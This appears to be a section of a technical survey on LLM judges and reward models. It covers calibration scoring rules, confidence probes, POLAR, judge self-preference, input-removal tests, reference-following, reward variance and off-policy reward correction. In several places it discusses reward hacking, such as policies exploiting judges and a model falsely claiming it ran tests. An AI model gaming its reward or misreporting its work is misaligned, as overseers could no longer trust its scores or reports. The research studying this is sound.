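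Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this penalty to train a model in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared penalty. If the model states its true probability, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its probability honestly. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct then has an expected reward of about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

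They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also trained a version rewarded only for correct answers and compared several ways of estimating that version's confidence. In the table, separation is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Other tasks" are six datasets that the models hadn't trained on.

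| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: separation | Calibration error | Other tasks: separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's statement, correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Model's statement, squared penalty added | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate model that reads the solution | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
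| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model's stated confidence carried no information about whether it was right. The penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and hardly changed accuracy, which was 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On the other tasks, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Under the scoring rule, a model does best on the training questions by stating its confidence honestly, but it may not do so on different questions.

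There is only weak direct evidence that rewarding a model for sounding certain makes its calibration worse, though one would expect it to. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. The model's calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within the range of chance.

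Scoring rules also don't cover everything a model might say about itself. "I ran the tests and they all passed" is false if the model didn't run them, even if the program works. A judge therefore can't verify the claim by checking the program and needs a record of what the model did.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

The last two rows of the table use information that doesn't appear in the response. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, its *hidden states*. Damani and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the hidden states from the final layer of the correctness-trained model. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts whether the answer is correct. Such a probe comes about as close as a judge can to receiving the producing model itself as input.

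The probe did worse than a separate model that read only the problem and the solution. The hidden states may still contain useful information, because the separate model was a full 7-billion-parameter network, while the probe could only add up numbers from one layer. A more flexible probe or an earlier layer might do better.

The probability that the model assigned to the words of its own answer separated correct from wrong answers on HotpotQA better than any other method in the table, but this advantage disappeared on the other tasks. The probabilities were also far too high, because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then writes it down with near certainty.

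Damani and colleagues used the probe to measure confidence after training, not as a reward. Using it as a reward would add the risk that the policy could raise its score by changing its hidden states without giving better answers, because reinforcement learning changes the network that produces those states. OpenAI recommends hiding the chain of thought from graders for a similar reason.

### Learning to tell authors apart

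POLAR, short for Policy Discriminative Learning, uses authorship to train a reward model. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from a result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalize a policy for moving too far from the model it started as. With such a penalty, the best policy $\pi^{*}$ and the starting model $\pi_0$ are related to the reward by

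$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + f(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $f(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If $\beta = 1$ and the best policy writes a certain response with probability 0.4 where the starting model wrote it with probability 0.1, the reward for that response is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ plus $f(x)$. To choose a reward is therefore to choose which model the policy should become. Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can learn its job by measuring how different two models are.

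The first stage of training needs no human labels. The researchers collect responses from many language models. For each prompt, they take two responses from one model, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one from another model, $b$. The reward model receives the prompt and a pair of responses, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big).$$

This unusual use of the Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to score a pair with one author higher than a pair with two.

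The second stage introduces human preferences. One model writes three responses to a prompt, and people rank them. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to the reference than the worst is. Because the same model wrote all three, differences in style between models can no longer explain the ranking.

When scoring a response, POLAR receives the prompt, a reference answer and the response, and returns a number that is higher when the response resembles the reference in the ways that training made important. It never receives the name or track record of the model that produced the response. Its inputs therefore place it among the judges that check a response against a reference.

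Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on questions with several ranked responses. The top response served as the reference, and the reward model had to prefer the second to the third. On STEM questions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose correctly in 81.0% of cases, compared with 54.8% for the best of five existing reward models. In creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. These gaps were unusually large. On average, POLAR led the largest competitor, a 72-billion-parameter model, by 5.8 points.

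The researchers scored each competing model with and without the reference in the prompt and kept the better result. But POLAR was the only model trained to score responses using a reference, and it was also the only one given references when the researchers used the reward models to train policies.

A further experiment separates the two ingredients. Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, InternLM3, with different versions of their reward model and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks:

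| Reward model used in training | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No reference, no authorship training | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Reference, no authorship training | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and authorship training (POLAR) | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The policy started at 56.5. The reference added 1.9 points with the smaller reward model and 1.0 with the larger one, and authorship training added another 3.2 and 2.4. Training the policy to imitate the references directly left it at 56.4, so the gain didn't come just from having good examples. But on the preference test, reward models without authorship training were already competitive, so the jump to 81.0% may come more from learning how to use a reference than from learning who wrote what.

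POLAR provides good evidence that a reward model can learn something useful by distinguishing between the models that produce responses. It doesn't test whether a judge scores more accurately when it is told which model produced a response.

### Judges that favor familiar text

The first stage of POLAR works only because responses carry traces of the models that wrote them, and other judges may pick up the same traces. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites experiments in which language models recognized their own outputs and favored them. It also cites later work that linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to whether a model from the judge's own family produced it.

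The two explanations lead to different remedies. If a judge favors text because it recognizes its own output, a developer can solve the problem by choosing a judge from another family. If it favors any text that resembles what it would have written, a judge from another family can have the same bias, since many models train on similar data and some train on each other's outputs. Rewriting every response in a common style might then help more, although it could remove differences that matter to users.

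A strong model may give its own answers high scores because they are better than its rivals' answers, not because it is biased. To distinguish the two, researchers need an independent measure of quality, or at least a second judge for comparison. Suppose a judge from family A gives A's answers an average of 7.5 and B's answers 7.0, while a judge from neither family gives them 7.3 and 7.0. Only the 0.2-point difference between the two judges' gaps suggests favoritism, and even that could be an ordinary disagreement about what makes a good answer.

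*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* tested whether five judges favored their own model family or the source of the training data. The judges scored two small models, one from the Granite family and one from the Qwen family, that the researchers had fine-tuned to coach dental hygiene students. The researchers flagged a judge only if its score gap between the two models differed from a control judge's gap in the expected direction by more than chance could explain. They flagged no judge for either bias. But both models had learned from the same examples, all written by Claude Sonnet 5, which may have removed much of the difference in style that a judge could recognize. No expert had graded the responses, so there was no independent measure of which model was better.

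## Whether judges use the information they are given

Giving a judge more information doesn't guarantee better scores. Three of the four views call for an additional input: a reference answer, a rival response or information about the model that wrote the response. The earlier calculation of how much such an input can reduce the error assumed that the judge uses it as well as possible. A real judge may ignore the input or rely on it too much. It may even ignore the prompt and score only how the response reads.

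### Changing one input at a time

Researchers can test whether a judge uses an input by removing it, or replacing it with a wrong one, while leaving everything else unchanged. They then compare the judge's scores before and after.

Score changes of the same size may or may not change the ranking. If removing the question lowers every score by 0.2, best-of-N selection still picks the same solution. But if four scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, each has also moved by 0.2, and selection now picks the second solution instead of the first.

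If removing an input doesn't change the judgment, the judge may have ignored the input, or it may have had the same information from another source. Replacing the input with a wrong version helps to distinguish the two, because if the judge ignores the input, the wrong version won't change the judgment either.

### Removing the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on four reward models that score mathematical solutions. The models scored each solution with its own question, with no question, or with the question from another problem. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of problems when the reward model picked the solution it scored highest out of eight. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions for the two Skywork models, and the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B wrote them for the two Llama models.

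| Reward model | No selection | Own question | No question | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork 7B, process | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Removing the question lowered performance by at most 3 points. When given the question from a different problem, the Llama reward models did slightly worse than no selection. Xu and colleagues also tested individual scores by replacing the numbers in the question with random ones. This generally changed the smallest Skywork model's scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

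They conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, not whether it is a valid answer to the question. But a reward model that ignored the question would select equally well when given the wrong question, so the sharp drop for the Llama models shows that they do use it. A good judge should show roughly the same drop, because every solution to the original problem is wrong for a different problem, so all eight deserve a low score and their order means little. Likewise, a solution that uses the original numbers usually becomes wrong when the numbers in the question change.

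Removing the question may do little harm because a worked solution repeats most of it. Take the problem "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20. How many rolls are left?" A typical solution says that 3 trays of 12 rolls make 36 rolls, and that 36 − 20 = 16 are left. Anyone who reads the solution can reconstruct the question and check the arithmetic. A judge needs the question only when the solution answers a different one. If the problem had asked how many rolls the baker made, every line of the solution would still be correct, but the answer would be wrong.

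Removing the question also has a larger effect than it appears to. Selection raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the Llama outcome model and by 8.2 with the Llama process model. Without the question, the gains fell to 7.4 and 6.3 points, a loss of about a quarter. The Skywork results are less informative because selection added only about two points even with all the information.

Responses to open-ended requests often repeat less of the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models and language-model judges on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness. With the original prompts, the average score for a prompt's four responses had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with their average human rating. When every prompt was replaced with the same short instruction, such as "Please respond," the correlation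 fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

The prompt clearly mattered here, but this correlation concerns which prompts received better responses overall, not which of the four responses was best. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also note that the fixed instruction may be unlike the inputs the models were trained on, which could explain some of the fall.

### Right and wrong source documents

Judges make heavy use of source documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that the passages didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this answer found no errors in three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

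The same pattern held when three judges had to decide whether claims followed from a source document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing gives 0.5. The choice of judge made far less difference, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Another experiment gave a language-model judge different combinations of four additional inputs. Only the source helped the judge find more errors, raising the share it found by 32 percentage points. A statement of the requirements reduced false alarms the most. The user's question did not help with either, perhaps because an answer usually makes clear what the question was.

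But the judge also relied on documents it should have ignored. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. So retrieving the wrong passage for a judge can make its judgments worse.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

*Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges follow a reference they have reason to think is false. The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. In a *random swap*, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. Thirteen judges then had to decide whether responses agreed with the reference provided.

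The judges often rejected responses that matched the reference exactly. In one example, the reference and the response both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge called the reference incorrect and marked the response wrong. The table shows how often seven of the judges accepted a response that matched the false reference on general-knowledge questions from NQ-Open.

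| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 74.9% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% |

When a judge's own wrong answer served as the false reference, its accuracy was almost the same as with the correct reference, so these failures don't come from an inability to compare two answers. Judges followed a false reference less often when it named a famous person instead of an obscure one, and more often when the question concerned a fact that changes quickly. In each case, they followed it less often when their own knowledge was probably firmer.

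The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. With the usual prompt, its accuracy on the NQ-Open questions was 37.3 points lower after a random swap than with the correct references. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced this loss to 22.5 points, and showing it a few examples reduced it to 33.3. Asking it to reason before the verdict increased the loss to 40.3, and taking a majority vote over several such attempts increased it to 42.7. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps, where it reduced the loss from 13.0 to 8.1 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into an incorrect one. In all 50, the judge relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

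They conclude that more capable judges don't solve the problem. This holds for size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and training a model to reason helped much more than asking GPT-4o to reason. Newer judges may therefore have little trouble following a reference. Reasoning wasn't enough for the small model Qwen3 4B, though. On science questions with random swaps, it accepted 92.7% of the responses that matched the false reference, but it also accepted the true answer, which contradicted the reference, 76% of the time.

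Whether overruling a reference is a mistake depends on the judge's task. If the reference contains a new fact, such as the winner of last week's election, the judge should follow it even though its training suggests a different answer. But many references are wrong, including many of the GPT-4 answers in MT-Bench, and a judge that detects the error is then more useful than one that follows the reference. The experiment counts every departure from the reference as an error, so it measures how often judges follow the reference, even when the reference is wrong.

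Krumdick and colleagues found the opposite problem. Their judges usually accepted false references and made errors as a result, often on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The two results are consistent if a judge relies less on a reference when it is more confident in its own answer. That is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but it does little to prevent errors when the reference is false and the judge can't answer the question itself.

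### When the reference leaves out a correct answer

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, used short factual questions to study how judges treat correct answers that the references omit. While developing their method, they found 26 answers that human annotators judged correct but a dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that received only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them average scores of 0.645 to 0.780.

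Feng and colleagues picked these 26 answers because the references had failed, so the scores show how much harm an incomplete reference can do but not how often this happens. A larger set of 624 answers gives a better idea of the frequency. A judge that used the references to mark each one correct or incorrect accepted five wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore strong evidence that an answer was correct, while a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

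In their grading method, FactForm, the judge normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. If the answer doesn't match, the judge consults a short note based on Wikipedia. A language model writes the note from the question without seeing the answer, so a wrong answer can't influence which facts the note includes. If the note doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

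Feng and colleagues tested the method on 998 new answers, 400 of which were labeled by people. They estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked as wrong were correct. Their main measure, the balanced error, is the average of the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean amount by which correct answers score below 1.

| Judge | All labeled answers | Answers the dataset marked wrong |
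|---|---|---|
| References only (three judges) | 0.112–0.116 | 0.316–0.346 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.087 | 0.214 |
| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.156 |

In the second row, removing the note raised the overall error by only 0.010, so most of the improvement over the best reference-only judge came from the grading form and the judge's own knowledge. The note mattered more for answers the dataset had marked wrong, where removing it raised the error by 0.058.

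Facts don't always improve on a good reference. On answers the dataset had marked correct, the simple reference-based judge had an error of 0.192, compared with 0.244 for FactForm. All the results in the table use one judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the reference-only judges.

### One scored example as an anchor

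In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tried to make a judge's ratings more consistent by showing it one scored example: a different prompt, a response to it and that response's score. They used 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2.

When GPT-5.4 rated each response once and saw no example, it gave the best of the four responses the highest score 71.7% of the time. Showing it a good response as an example raised this to 72.4%, and showing it a bad one raised it to 73.8%. These gains are small, since the margin of error on the 71.7% figure is about 2 points. An example from a different category, such as a safety question before a mathematics problem, also gave 72.4%, so the judge seems to have learned something general about the scale from the example rather than what a good answer looks like in a particular category.

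Even this benefit disappeared when the judge rated each response eight times and averaged the ratings. Its accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. Averaging had apparently already removed the noise that the example helped to reduce.

A single sentence about what to look for was more useful. For mathematics, for example, it was an instruction to check that the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. With these sentences, the judge's accuracy was 74.7% using one rating and 83.6% using eight.

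### Removal tests that would settle the question

Few tests that remove some of a judge's inputs cover long, open-ended answers. One exception is *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which three language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement was 0.77 with all the inputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.57 without the grading rules and to 0.47 without the reference answer. GPT-5.4 Pro also gave higher marks on average without the rules.

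The judges evidently used both inputs. But their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate, because three judges who all follow a flawed model answer will agree with each other. A better test would compare each judge with experts who had graded the essays without seeing the model answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) removes the response itself and tests whether a rubric's wording alone predicts the judge's verdict. If a program given only the criterion "The response advises seeing a doctor" can predict that the judge will mark it as met, the judge may be relying partly on the criterion's wording instead of on the response.

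To test whether judges use the prompt, researchers need pairs in which one response answers the prompt and the other is a good answer to a slightly different request. Whitehouse and colleagues already built such pairs to train J1. If both responses are equally well written, a judge that can't see the prompt should choose correctly about half the time, and a judge that uses it should do much better. These pairs avoid the problem with worked solutions, from which a judge can infer the question without seeing the prompt.

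Testing whether a judge uses a rival response requires a different experiment. The rewriting experiments on pairwise judges showed that a rival's style can change a verdict, but they did not show whether the judge uses the rival's content. Researchers could keep the rival's style fixed and change one fact so that it contradicts the first response instead of confirming it. A judge that uses the content should be more confident in the first response when the rival agrees with it and less confident when the rival disagrees, as in the bridge example.

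Information about which model wrote a response may be the easiest input to test, because it should matter for some judgments and not for others. Researchers could give a judge the same half-finished proof twice, first with the track record of a strong model and then with that of a weak one. The judge's estimate of whether the model will finish the proof should change, but its verdict on whether the lines so far are correct should not. If the verdict changes too, the model's reputation is biasing it, which anonymous marking is meant to prevent.

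## Whether a judge that ranks responses well also trains models well

A judge that uses its inputs well may still train models poorly. Developers usually choose judges by their accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of prompts for which the better response gets the higher score. The benchmark's responses are fixed and come from many models, but during training the judge scores only one policy's responses, and that policy keeps changing as it learns from the scores. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while most reinforcement-learning algorithms also use the gaps between them.

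### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-N selection and in training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

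Leading models on the first RewardBench, which used pairs of responses, scored at least 20 points lower on the new version. Some of that drop comes from the format, which compares the good response with three bad ones instead of one. If a judge ranks the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it would rank it above all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

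The sixth area tests the gaps between scores. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", a good judge should give "red" and "green" similar scores and score both well above any wrong answer. Part of the grade therefore depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

For the selection test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the responses they selected.

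The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60, while very weak reward models produced weaker policies.

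Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which the researchers built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, did much worse than this and often failed to improve the policy. Yet the Llama and Tulu models share the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts than the one used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the finished model. Their experiments don't explain why a shared origin matters so much.

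### Accurate scores that are too close together

An accurate judge can train a model slowly if its scores barely differ. Reinforcement learning favors responses that score above the policy's average, so training has little effect when almost all of the policy's likely responses get nearly the same score, even if the judge ranks them perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the responses that a policy $\pi$ writes to a prompt:

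$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount satisfies

$$t \ge C\, V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on the size of the desired gain, the maximum length of a response, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as to gains in the judge's own score.

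Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. One model writes the response scoring 0 half the time and the one scoring 1 half the time, so its average score is 0.5 and its reward variance is 0.25. Another model splits its responses evenly between those scoring 0 and 0.1, so its average is 0.05 and its variance is 0.0025. Its variance is 100 times smaller, so the lower bound on its training time is $100^{1/3} \approx 4.6$ times larger if the other terms are equal.

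The effect already appears in the first training step. Consider a policy with two possible responses whose scores differ by $d$, where the better one has probability $p$. The average reward rises at a rate of $p(1-p)d$ with respect to the better response's logit (the number the network converts to a probability). With $p = 0.5$, the rate is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.025 for a gap of 0.1. A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly later, so the proof also requires showing that low variance keeps the higher derivatives small.

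Changing the score of 0.1 to 0.001 keeps all four responses in the same order, so the judge's accuracy stays the same, but the second model's variance falls to 0.00000025 and its bound becomes about 22 times larger again. Moving the scores even closer together increases the bound without limit. Razin and colleagues use this idea to prove that a perfectly accurate judge can train a model arbitrarily slowly. They also construct an almost completely inaccurate judge that trains it faster. This judge gives one good response a much higher score than all the others and ranks nearly everything else wrongly, so the model soon learns to write the good response.

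But high variance isn't enough, because a judge whose scores vary widely for the wrong reasons will quickly train the policy to write bad responses. A perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice for best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

A further theorem shows that different starting models can need different judges. This is true even for finished solutions, which deserve the same score whichever model wrote them, unlike the half-finished solutions discussed earlier. For example, a geometry problem might have two correct solutions, one using algebra and the other a diagram. One judge gives a high score only to the algebraic solution, and another only to the diagram. A model that almost never tries algebra gets the same low score from the first judge for nearly everything it writes, so it learns very slowly from that judge but quickly from the second. The opposite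 holds for a model that almost never draws diagrams.

These results rest on simplifications. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but the theorems about accurate judges and different starting models assume a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate number for every possible response. What it learns about one response therefore doesn't carry over to similar ones. All the proofs also assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses.

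GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. The bound doesn't account for this division, which removes much of the penalty for small gaps but also magnifies random error in the scores when the standard deviation is small. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also held in experiments with GRPO.

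### Testing variance and accuracy

In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues trained the policy, Pythia-2.8B, with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself (on-policy) and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave them a perfectly accurate judge with low variance.

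| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the trained reward models raised the policy's ArmoRM scores faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training. The gains from the less accurate judges leveled off sooner, and true quality sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

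After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in true quality at 0.83. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on other models' responses and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and Razin and colleagues designed one of them to be accurate but slow at improving the policy. As they note, the results don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

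The table also shows why a benchmark can mislead. The reward model trained only on other models' responses would have come first among the five on a typical benchmark, but it was the worst at ranking this policy's responses.

In a second set of experiments, they trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. Which reward model produced the best policy depended on the starting model. The reward model with the lowest score on the first RewardBench, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased its own scores the most. But those scores were inaccurate, so true quality did not improve as much as the scores did.

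### When the policy moves away from the judge's training data

Reward variance at the start of training doesn't capture what happens later, when the policy writes responses unlike those the judge learned from. Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to about 100 words but dislike any longer than that. A very simple judge can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If it learns from the starting model's summaries, and most of those have 40 to 80 words, it learns that longer is better, and more comparisons between such summaries only confirm this. Training with this judge then pushes the policy towards 200-word summaries, for which the rule is wrong.

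A judge flexible enough to represent people's preferences exactly would avoid this problem, given unlimited data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama assume that real reward models can only approximate those preferences, so the best approximation depends on which responses the judge has to score. A judge fitted to the starting model's responses is then an *inconsistent* estimate of the best judge for the current policy, meaning that even unlimited comparisons won't close the gap.

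Their remedy is *importance weighting*, which retrains the judge on the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the current policy, the weight of a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and other response $y_l$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

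If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. If it is half as likely to write each, the weight is 1/4. In the summary example, the few long summaries in the original data would gain weight, and the judge could learn that shorter is now better without any new labels.

To calculate the weights, developers need the probability that each model assigns to every response in the training data. The method therefore can't be used directly on preference data from unknown models, a limitation that Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. The judge still receives only the prompt and the response, but information about the model that produced the response affects its scores through the weights.

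The weights can also become extreme. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so small differences at each token multiply into very large ratios, and a few pairs can dominate the retraining. The paper's bound on the judge's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. One term of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight doubles, you need four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

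In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into about 1.014, so the correction was very mild. They also retrained the judge only once every 100,000 training samples, because retraining it after every update would take too long.

A separate reward model, used in place of human judges, compared the policies' responses with reference responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model won 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after the new method, averaged over three runs. Three other models gained 9 to 28 points on this task. On chatbot prompts, two models gained only about three points each.

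The weighting may not account for most of the new method's gain. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, measuring the distance from the previous stage's policy instead of from the original model. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6% and PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%. Adding a reweighted judge raised this to 68.6% with one retraining and to 71.7% with two. About two-thirds of the full gain therefore came from the new penalty alone. Simply weakening the ordinary penalty did not do as well as the new one.

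*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem by creating new comparisons. After each round of training, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns, without human labels, to score the new policy's answers higher. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on AlpacaEval rose from 23.1% to 54.1% with this method, compared with 47.2% after repeated rounds of Direct Preference Optimization.

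Training the judge to prefer a newer policy's responses over an older one's works only if the newer policy really is better. If it has learned to exploit the judge, the labels teach the judge to reward the exploit even more. Shi and colleagues discard a pair when the existing judge strongly prefers the older response, but that doesn't remove these exploits, because the judge prefers the newer response in those cases.

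### Judges that reason before they answer

Two studies from 2026 compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a verdict immediately. Both used a large "gold" judge instead of people to label the training data for smaller judges, and later to score the policies those judges trained.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as the gold judge. The smaller judges are versions of Qwen3 that score responses from 0 to 9. The paper measures their agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

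| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies according to gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High scores |

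A judge's agreement on fixed responses did not predict how well it trained policies. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but policies trained with it received high scores from the gold judge. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but policies trained with it ended up reward hacking.

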